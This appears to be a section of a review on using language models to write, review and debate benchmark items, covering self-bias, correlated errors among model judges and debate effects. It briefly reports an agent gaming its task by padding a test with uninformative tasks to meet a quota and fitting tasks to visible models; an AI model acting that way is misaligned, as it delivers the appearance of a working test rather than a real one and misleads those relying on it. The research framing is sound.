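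The published averages allow a rough correction for item difficulty. The whole panel scored 4.2 points lower on Qwen's items than on the rest, so Qwen's 3.1-point deficit on its own items becomes an advantage of 1.1. GPT's items were easier, so its advantage shrinks, also to 1.1. The other families fall between −1.2 and +0.8, except for Claude at −6.1. Claude's figure is based on 243 answers to its own items, so its margin of error is about five points either way.

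These gaps are smaller than the self-bias in *Silencer*, where a model gained about six points on its own mathematics test. One likely reason is that Zheng and colleagues measured them after removing items that the quality judge flagged for wrong keys, which were the largest source of self-bias in *Silencer*. The subjects and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The figures also don't separate self-bias from family bias. Claude had one model in each role, while GPT had one generator and two answerers.

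### One model as builder, judge and answerer

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of material as well as the writing of questions. Its system, BenchHarness, starts from a short request, such as one for a test of whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk over them.

1. Planning agents split the request into one to three subtasks, search for labelled datasets that could supply material, and decide how many items to draw from each.
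2. For each sample, the generator considers two or three ideas, develops one, and writes an item with evidence for its key.
3. A reviewer can ask for one repair, and a final review then accepts or rejects the item.
4. A model takes the finished test. An agent studies the sound items that it got wrong and writes advice for a harder set from the same sources.

GPT-6.1 Sol built all 16 tests in the main experiment, each with 200 items. Most tests went through step 4 once or twice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Seed 2.1 Turbo then judged all 3,200 items on format, use of the source material, fit to the request and validity of the answer. Average scores ranged from 98.3 to 99.9 out of 100.

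Model judges may be generous to model-written items. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini judge and an OpenAI judge both rated model-written multiple-choice questions slightly above questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The human results from Xiong and colleagues are therefore more informative than ratings by models. Two people examined 50 items from each test, and over 99% passed for both use of the material and fit to the request. Reviewers also checked the answers to all 3,200 items and found 59 faulty ones, or 1.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol helped with that check, so the reviewers may have missed some errors that the model would also make.

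GPT-6.1 Sol also took the tests. It averaged 95.4% on the seven tests that use images and text but no audio, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model from another developer. GPT-6.1 Sol may be the stronger model, but its ability can't be separated from self-bias without tests from another generator.

The geography test gives limited evidence of shared errors. Reviewers found 7 faulty items among its 200, yet GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each matched the key on 197. If these scores cover the items that the reviewers checked, each model must have matched the key on at least four of the seven faulty ones. Some of those items may have had two correct options, so matching the key was not a mistake. Where the key was wrong and Gemini matched it, a Gemini reviewer would probably have approved the item.

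In a smaller experiment, four generators built three of the tests in two ways: with BenchHarness, and with a single agent that handled the whole job. These are the judges' average scores out of 100:

| Generator | Answer validity, single agent | Answer validity, BenchHarness | Fit to request, single agent | Fit to request, BenchHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.1 | 98.9 | 90.1 | 99.6 |
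| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.0 | 94.3 | 72.1 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.4 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.2 | 94.9 | 75.1 | 92.0 |

Planning and review helped the three weaker generators most. Their deficit in answer validity fell from 8–11 points to 4–5. Favouritism may explain part of the remaining deficit, since GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the two judges.

### Refinement in EvalBuilder

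Step 4 of BenchHarness had little effect on the judges' scores, although 77% of candidates passed the final review with it and 68% without. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested refinement against a known target. An agent had 16 hours to build about 50 tasks that would rank ten models in the same order as an expensive test, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The agent was given seven models' results on the expensive test and could try its draft tasks on those models, while the other three were hidden from it.

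Their main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the new test puts in the same order as the expensive one. Random ordering would score about 50%. Five agents each built one test per target, and Zhu and colleagues then collected fresh answers from all ten models. Pairwise accuracy averaged 53% and ranged from 40.5% to 68.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest score, on Terminal-Bench.

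The tests seemed to improve a great deal during construction. The table shows how pairwise accuracy, in percent, changed for three tests that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail.

| Agent and target | First valid version | Best version | Final test, fresh answers, seven visible models | Final test, fresh answers, pairs with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 35 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
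| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 38 | 90 | 67 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 60 | 90 | 55 | 32 |

Much of the improvement disappeared with fresh answers. Two of the tests still ended above their starting figure, and one ended below it. Zhu and colleagues did not collect fresh answers for the early versions, so the lasting effect of refinement is uncertain.

Some revisions clearly repaired the tests. Claude corrected several wrong answer keys and rewrote tasks after finding that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its 50 tasks. Other revisions fitted the test to the seven visible models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks whose scores matched the target ranking, then added 31 on which those models all scored the same, to reach the required minimum of 40.

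Tests with more tasks did not always provide more evidence. The scoring program that GPT-5.4 wrote for its Terminal-Bench version had rules for only six tasks, and it gave every non-blank answer to the other tasks a score of 0.1. A reviewer who read only the questions and reference answers would have missed this fault, but scoring one good and one bad answer per task would have exposed it.

A clear brief may help more than extra rounds of revision. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built ten-task tests for research agents and revised them over ten rounds. It also reviewed the tests, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 5, which did not help build the tests, scored 98.0 on one that Muse Spark had designed without human direction. On a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus scored 83.1 when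 a person had given Muse Spark a one-sentence goal, and 65.9 when the person had supplied detailed instructions and source material.

### Whether to add a weaker generator

Suppose each model's true share of bad drafts equaled its rejection rate, 3.5% for GPT-5 mini and 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. If the checks caught 80% of the bad drafts and rejected nothing else, about 0.7% of GPT-5 mini's accepted items would be bad, and 3.2% of Qwen3-Next's. A test with half its items from each model would then have about 2% bad items, compared with 0.7% if GPT-5 mini wrote them all. Qwen3-Next would need only about 10% more drafts than GPT-5 mini to produce the same number of accepted items.

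By the dilution rule from *Silencer*, a second generator also halves the first one's advantage. More generally, adding one generator to T others, all with equal shares, has these effects:

- Each existing generator's advantage falls by b / (T(T + 1)), where b is its advantage on a test it wrote alone.
- The share of bad items rises by (w − g) / (T + 1), where w is the new generator's share and g is the others' average share.

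If b is six points, as in *Silencer*'s mathematics tests, and w − g is 2.5 points, a second generator reduces the advantage by 3 points and raises the share of bad items by 1.25 points. A seventh reduces the advantage by only 0.14 points and raises the share of bad items by 0.36 points. The benefit shrinks faster than the harm, so a weak generator is much easier to justify as the second than as the seventh. *Silencer*'s weighting can limit the harm by giving less weight to a generator whose results disagree with the pool.

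But if b is only one point, which is closer to most of the corrected family gaps in Zheng and colleagues' filtered items, even the second generator removes just half a point of advantage while adding the same 1.25 points of bad items. Good filtering could therefore make a weak generator less useful, because it leaves less self-bias to dilute. Self-bias can do more harm than bad items, though, because it can reverse the order of two close models, while bad items that affect all models equally mostly shrink the gaps between them. The new generator also gains an advantage if it appears in the ranking.

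Two studies of training data are loosely comparable. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that mixing more than two sources of questions made the trained models worse. In *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026), a study of speech recognition, the best pair of generators slightly outperformed the best single one, but adding a third, fourth and fifth made results worse. In both cases, quality soon mattered more than variety. Neither study measured self-bias, so they inform only the possible drawbacks of using several models.

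Zheng and colleagues did not establish how many bad items from each generator get past the checks. Reliably telling 0.7% from 3.2% would take expert review of about 500 accepted items per generator, and their human check covered at most 25. Their domain cards also gave every generator the same topics, so the study provides little evidence on whether a weaker generator would cover topics that a stronger one misses. But they have released the items and all the models' answers, so a researcher could pool the tests with and without Qwen3-Next and see how the ranking changes.

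## Nine judges, two effective votes: shared errors in review panels

The number of bad items that reach a finished test depends on the reviewers as well as the generators. As with the two reviewers in Skill-Use, a panel helps more when its members' mistakes overlap less. If each of three reviewers misjudges 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of items when their errors are independent, and on 20% when they all misjudge the same ones.

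### Calculating effective votes

The effective number of votes measures this overlap. It is the number of independent judges that would give as much information as the panel. To calculate it, write a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. Then correlate the lists of every pair of judges and take the average correlation, ρ. For n judges,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

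The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each list has variance s², the average of n lists has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent lists has variance s²/m. The number of effective votes is the value of m that makes these two variances equal.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.391 for nine language models, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

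Five such judges would give 1.95 effective votes and a hundred would give 2.52. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with this correlation can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives the same limit for averaged scores and recommends panels of three, on the grounds that correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 leave little to gain from more judges. That slightly understates the gain at the lower end of the range. With a correlation of 0.3, going from three judges to nine raises the effective votes from 1.9 to 2.6.

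### Fifty-one items that every judge got wrong

The nine judges came from seven developers. OpenAI and Meta each had two models, and Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek had one each. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label was the answer key. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs, chosen so that people had disagreed a little on a third of them, moderately on another third, and a lot on the rest.

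Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their error rates gives about 0.00004, so if their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on about 0.04 items. Allowing for differences in item difficulty, the expected number is still less than one. All nine were actually wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%.

Some of these items had doubtful keys. Thirty-six of the 51 were among the items people disagreed about most, and on 22 of them fewer than half the annotators chose the key. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ten human labels per item, drawn at random from the hundred, gave 5.8 effective votes on the full set.

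The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates was predicted to be right on 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Better ways of combining the votes helped little. The more stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did better, gaining 3.5 points over a majority vote by giving less weight to judges that tend to fail together. However, their weights also favour more accurate judges, which may account for part of the gain.

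### When every reviewer must approve

Accepting only items that all the reviewers approve reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the nine-judge study, all nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong. Unanimity is still informative, since the average judge was wrong on about a third of all items.

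A simple statistical model, the beta-binomial, can estimate how much each extra reviewer adds. It assumes that judges have the same average error rate but that some items are harder for all of them. Given only the average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine judges would be right on 288 items and all nine wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51, so the model fits well.

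The table applies the same model to reviewers who each miss 20% of wrong items.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrong items accepted, independent errors | Wrong items accepted, correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.8% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 1.9% |

If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, three reviewers would let about seven through and nine would let about two through. The extra reviewers would also reject more sound drafts. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound drafts, three reviewers would reject about 89 of them and nine would reject about 145. Going from three reviewers to nine would thus remove about five more wrong drafts and about 56 more sound ones. These figures assume that reviewers' errors are as correlated on wrong drafts as on sound ones, which the study did not test.

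### What mixing families buys

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a panel that did beat all of its members. The Amazon researchers wanted to check the labels on 12,726 model-written product descriptions. Each judge decided whether a description supported a stated fact, contradicted it, or left it open. For example, a laptop stand's "Silver Finish" supports the claim that it is silver, contradicts the claim that it is black, and leaves its weight open. Seven models from different developers each judged every description with three prompts, giving 21 configurations.

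The 21 configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes because their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations in the same family, meaning the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between configurations in different families. By the formula, adding prompts for one model could never give more than 1/0.53, or 1.9, effective votes, while adding families could give up to 2.9.

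The next table compares different kinds of panels. The effective votes are calculated from the correlations, and the accuracies for the smaller panels are averages over the possible combinations of judges.

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 1.0 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 1.5 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 1.8 | 91.8% |
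| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 2.3 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% |

Three models were about two percentage points more accurate than one model with three prompts, using the same number of calls. An average panel of three models scored slightly below the best single configuration, which reached 92.1%, but the full panel scored three points above it.

The full panel's lead is probably overstated. The researchers accepted the generator's label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel counts as correct on all of these descriptions, which make up 88.9% of the total. An expert audit suggests that about 2.4% of the accepted labels, or roughly 270, are wrong. Without credit for those, the panel's accuracy would be about 93%. The best single judge would have to be right on about three quarters of the 270 to match the panel, which seems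 unlikely, so the panel is probably still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

The nine-judge panel had almost as many effective votes but did not clearly beat its best member. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, not differences in their accuracy, so a panel can have a reasonable number of them and still outvote a judge that is much better than the others. But a builder often doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and the panel scored higher than the average judge in both studies, by 4.5 points in the nine-judge study and about 7 in *SynthAVE*, before any correction for the unreviewed labels.

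Mixing developers has a smaller effect when compared with using different models from the same developer. In the nine-judge study, the two same-developer pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

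One reason may be that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This agreement rose by about 2 points when the models shared a developer, and by more than 5 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. The correlation could therefore be higher than 0.391 for a panel of current leading models.

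Using a different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On 84 of the ratings where Jev was confident and wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, which may explain some of the overlap.

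Using judges from different model families can still reduce favouritism, much as pooling generators reduces self-bias in *Silencer*. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families gave answers from their own family 3 to 8 points more support than the other judges did.

### From labelling to reviewing test items

A model that labels sentence pairs or product descriptions has to choose an answer. A model that reviews test questions also has to notice when a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, so reviewers' errors might overlap more or less than labellers' errors do.

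Checking whether a program is correct is similar to checking an answer key. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs. The seven judges amounted to 2.61 effective votes, and their majority was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best judge. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The number of effective votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose to 84.3%.

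All the gain came from programs on which the judges had split four to three, because a single vote cannot change a wider result. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were on wider votes. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time. This result favours the tests somewhat, because they were part of the full set that defined a correct program and so could never reject a correct program. Still, a builder who can check an answer by calculating or running it should probably do that before adding another reviewer.

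Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied how models review actual test items. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a key that marks the acceptable one. Three models from different developers chose the better sentence without seeing the key. For 19 of the 348 English pairs, at most half of the human judges agreed with the key. A majority vote of the models caught 11% of these 19 pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

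The majority rule was partly responsible for the panel's low catch rate. Individually, the models caught 9%, 17% and 20%. Judging by these figures, flagging a pair whenever any model objected would have caught between 26% and 35%, still fewer than one person caught. The English sample is very small, though, and on Quebec French the panel came closer to a single person, catching 39% against the person's 50%.

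The reviewing models' false alarms are more worrying. Tang and Qu had ten other models take the test. Among pairs that people judged sound, these models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. Gemini therefore shared errors with the models taking the test, and its review removed many of the items that exposed their weaknesses. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so a test builder who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed the problem.

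The BenchGuard results are more hopeful. Tu and colleagues' counts for the 24 bioinformatics faults imply an average correlation of about 0.20 to 0.25 between the five reviewers' misses, or 2.5 to 2.8 effective votes. Five reviewers with the nine-judge study's correlation would have only 1.95. But 24 faults are too few to show that test-item reviewers' errors overlap less, and most of these faults were unclear instructions, not wrong answer keys.

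A firm answer would require reviewers from many model families to work separately on several hundred items with independently confirmed faults, mixed with sound items. Researchers could then calculate the correlation between reviewers' errors separately for wrong keys, ambiguous questions, shallow items and false alarms. They would also need to compare these reviewers with repeated runs of one model, which the BenchGuard study did not do.

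## Does debate among reviewers reduce bias or amplify it?

The judges in those panels voted without seeing one another's reasons. In a debate, reviewers read and answer each other's arguments before the final verdict. One argument for debate is that a reviewer may notice a fault only after someone else names it. In the first draft of the pump problem, a reviewer who assumed that both pumps were running might object only to the key. A second reviewer could point out that the question never says whether pump B is running, and the first could confirm this by rereading one sentence. Debate also gives a judge specific claims to check instead of a whole item, as in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

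In a debate, reviewers may give way to a confident majority even when it is wrong. Suppose three of five reviewers add the two rates and approve the wrong key. A vote would accept the item, but the 3–2 split would show that it is doubtful. If the other two reviewers then give way, the item passes unanimously, with no split to show the doubt. Reviewers who share an error may also become surer of it when they see the others repeat it.

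In nearly all the experiments on this question, models judged answers, programs, essays or summaries. Only one experiment included a task similar to reviewing test questions.

### Agreement without better verdicts

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven developers judge whether programs were correct. The models first worked separately, then spent three rounds seeing each other's verdicts and short excerpts from their reasons. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model dissented on any of them. Sending disputed cases to a person could therefore have caught two thirds of the majority's errors before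 the debate, but none after three rounds.

The arguments themselves had little effect. When Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them anything from the other judges, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as it did in the full debate. When Shu showed them the other judges' verdicts without the reasons, it rose by 91.5% as much. When Shu showed them randomly invented verdicts, 89.5% of the judges' changes still went towards the displayed majority.

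The round-by-round figures cover 291 of the original 600 programs, and the other comparisons also leave many out. Shu dropped a program whenever a judge gave an unreadable response, and it was usually the same judge. The dropped programs were more contested, so it is unclear how debate affects the hardest cases.

### Four biases, round by round

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate makes judges more sensitive to things that should not matter. Each judge compared two answers to the same request. The researchers then changed the prompt in one of four ways and counted how often the verdict stayed the same:

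- They swapped the order of the answers (position bias).
- They lengthened one answer without making it noticeably better (verbosity bias).
- They added a statement that most people preferred one answer (bandwagon bias).
- They asked the judge to reason through the task before comparing the answers (chain-of-thought bias).

In the debate design, a judge gave a verdict, a critic responded, and the judge could change its mind in each of three rounds. In the other design, several judges gave separate verdicts, and a "meta-judge" either picked one or wrote its own. These are the percentages of unchanged verdicts in the debate design, averaged over nine pairings of judge and critic on MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from many models:

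| Change to the prompt | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | 79 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Length of one answer | 73 | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| Claimed majority view | 75 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Reasoning first | 82 | 71 | 72 | 72 |

Consistency fell by four to ten points after the first exchange and barely recovered. It held up better when three models acted as meta-judges, each reading four separate verdicts and then writing its own. Compared with judging alone, their average consistency rose from 81% to 83% and from 73% to 75% on two tests, and fell from 76% to 75% and from 85% to 84% on the other two.

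Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias because it made verdicts less consistent. But consistency would also fall if debate made verdicts more random, and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Repeating the debates with unchanged prompts would show how much of the drop is random.

A critic without the bias can help. With a critic modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it, GPT-4o mini's consistency when the order changed reached 83% after three rounds, up from 79% alone. But Llama 3.3 70B did worse with this critic on a second dataset than it had alone.

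*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) measured self-bias directly. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers written by those two models. At a low temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), an initial preference for the judges' own model spread through the group within one or two rounds. Higher temperatures weakened the effect.

Okawa explains this with an equation from the physics of magnets. In simplified form, it is

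m′ = tanh((am + b) / T)

where m is the balance of votes between two options, from −1 to 1, and m′ is the balance after the next round. The pull of the other judges is a, each judge's own preference is b, and T is the temperature. Suppose T = 1 and b = 0.1, so a judge working alone picks the favoured option 55% of the time. With a weak pull of 0.5, discussion raises this to 60%. With a pull of 1.5, it reaches about 95%. A slight preference can therefore become a near-consensus once a/T exceeds about 1, though in small groups the change is more gradual.

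### When one reviewer has to be strict

Adversarial review assigns at least one model to find fault. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a role affects scores. A strict judge and a lenient judge scored essays and summaries from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The table gives the results for 600 Korean essays, averaged over six models. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores.

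| Design | Average score | Error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 3.49 | | |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

If the strict and lenient judges had equal influence, the debate would have settled near 3.15, halfway between their separate averages, but it settled at 2.90, closer to the strict judges' average. On the summaries, the debate also settled below the halfway point, at 3.83 compared with 3.95.

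Song and colleagues blame the unequal roles more than the discussion itself. That fits the average scores, but the rankings suggest that the discussion is more to blame. The strict judge working alone ranked the essays about as well as the neutral judge did, and debate lowered the rank correlation even when both judges were neutral. A builder can lower the pass mark to allow for a strict reviewer, but that won't correct a ranking that discussion has made worse.

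Strict reviewers could cause good test items to be rejected in the same way. If a builder accepts items that score at least 4, and strictness lowers scores by 0.45 points as it did in the essay debates, the builder will reject sound items that a neutral reviewer would have scored between 4.0 and 4.4. This is an inference from results on essays. A reviewer who must prove a specific fault may be less prone to excess strictness than one who gives a general score.

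Assigning the strict and lenient judge roles to different models did not bring the error below that of Gemma 3 27B alone, which was 0.53 on the essays. With Gemma as the strict judge and Qwen3.5 9B as the lenient one, the error was 0.75, and when they swapped roles it rose to 1.14.

### Debates that fall short of their best member

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers from two "student" models were correct. One of the student models was also a judge. Each judge had a reference answer and made 64,824 judgments. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Ten three-judge juries voted without discussion, and the best of them was right 89.61% of the time. That lead of 0.06 points is negligible, especially since the researchers picked the best jury after seeing the results.

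Debate did worse. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member:

- Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy.
- Three copies of Phi-4-mini reached 86.92%, compared with 87.61%.
- The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, which was 3.29 points below its strongest member.

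Laddha and colleagues suggest that judges have little to discuss when a verdict is just "correct" or "incorrect", so a confident mistake can spread. The judges also had a reference answer, which probably left little for a second judge to discover. Reviewers of a draft question have no trusted answer key, so they might gain more from discussion, or mislead one another more.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found similar losses when models answered questions themselves. They compared majority votes before and after two rounds of debate, using ten combinations of three models on three tests. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though many differences were small. The largest drop was on MMLU, where one Llama and two weaker Mistral models went from 40% to 28%. But GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral together improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test. Models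 were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling them they would earn a reward only for correct answers did not significantly reduce these changes.

### One critique for a weaker judge

The most favourable results come from debates in which a separate model judges the answer and the debaters do not vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison version, there was no critic, and the first model defended its answer.

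The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, based on the researchers' review of transcripts in which its verdict was right.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
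| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing from the same pairings, so the study can't show which matters more.

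Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which is also what a builder wants from a review of answer keys. Rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. The judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A builder who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without running the judge. The judge is useful when the builder wants a separate check on the critic's claims.

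These experiments concern answers, but Elasky and colleagues also ran debates on BigCodeBench, a programming test. The debates exposed mismatches between some problem descriptions and the automatic checks that score solutions, and the researchers produced a corrected version of the benchmark. This suggests that debate can reveal faulty items, though it doesn't show how many a single reviewer would have missed.

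### Checking model-written mathematics problems

The closest test of item review is in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). In one of its three tasks, models check whether a mathematics problem written by GPT-4 meets a list of requirements. In the other two, they look for mistakes in GPT-4's fact-checking and in its decisions about whether questions can be answered.

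The researchers compared three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned verdict and tries to persuade a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models revise their verdicts until they agree. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, the models add missing evidence, admit weaknesses in their own claims and accept good points from each other. The models debate only if their first verdicts differ, and a program checks that their quotations match the source exactly.

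The F2 scores below are for the mathematics problems, averaged over ten runs. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 76.8 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 89.1 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
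| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 89.1 | 54.3 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 87.1 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 87.8 |

Competitive debate made results much worse, while collaborative debate roughly matched the better model working alone. Collaborative debate did better across all three tasks, gaining 2.1 to 2.6 points on three of the four pairings and losing 1.5 on the other.

The F2 scores also make it hard to see that there were many false alarms. The published F1 and F2 scores from a separate run with the first pair imply that collaborative debate found essentially all the faulty mathematics problems, but that about 36% of the problems it flagged were sound. GPT-4o mini alone had almost the same rate, at 34%.

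Chen and colleagues trace the failures to what each kind of debate rewards. Competitive debaters misread the requirements, invented evidence and sounded more certain than they should have. Consensus-seeking debaters repeated each other and dropped useful objections. The researchers also offer a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two. But the proof compares the best outcome of collaborative debate with the worst outcome of competitive debate, so the definitions partly decide the result, and the experiments are better evidence.

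### What separates success from failure

In the clearest test of independent first verdicts, Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial test run, as in the earlier study of program judges, but this time did so for every judge in turn. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials and never made it worse. The eight corrections involved only two programs, so the benefit was small. One round of debate removed almost all the close votes, so the replacement no longer changed anything. Recording verdicts before reviewers see each other's should preserve information about close votes in item review too, though no study here has tested that.

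The evidence that **checkable claims** help is less direct. Elasky and colleagues observed that debate helped where judges checked the critic's claims, but they did not assign some judges to check and others not to. Chen and colleagues' main comparison changes several things at once, including the debaters' goals and the quotation check. Checkable evidence probably matters, but these comparisons do not isolate its effect.

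Researchers have tested combining different model families, with mixed results. Okawa found that a group of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of identical models when making an artificial choice with no right answer. When the models judged answers, Okawa mixed only temperatures, which also reduced self-bias. Elasky and colleagues got their gains without mixing families, while Laddha and colleagues found that debates between different models did worse than those between copies of one model.

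Mixing models can still provide useful disagreement. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. The reductions were larger for models from different companies. A debate provides this benefit only if the correct model keeps its position and the judge recognises that it is right.

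The case for using a judge outside the debate rests mostly on inference. Ma and colleagues' meta-judges were more consistent than their debating judges, but the meta-judges also read separate verdicts and faced no critic instructed to disagree. Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates worked about equally well whichever model judged them.

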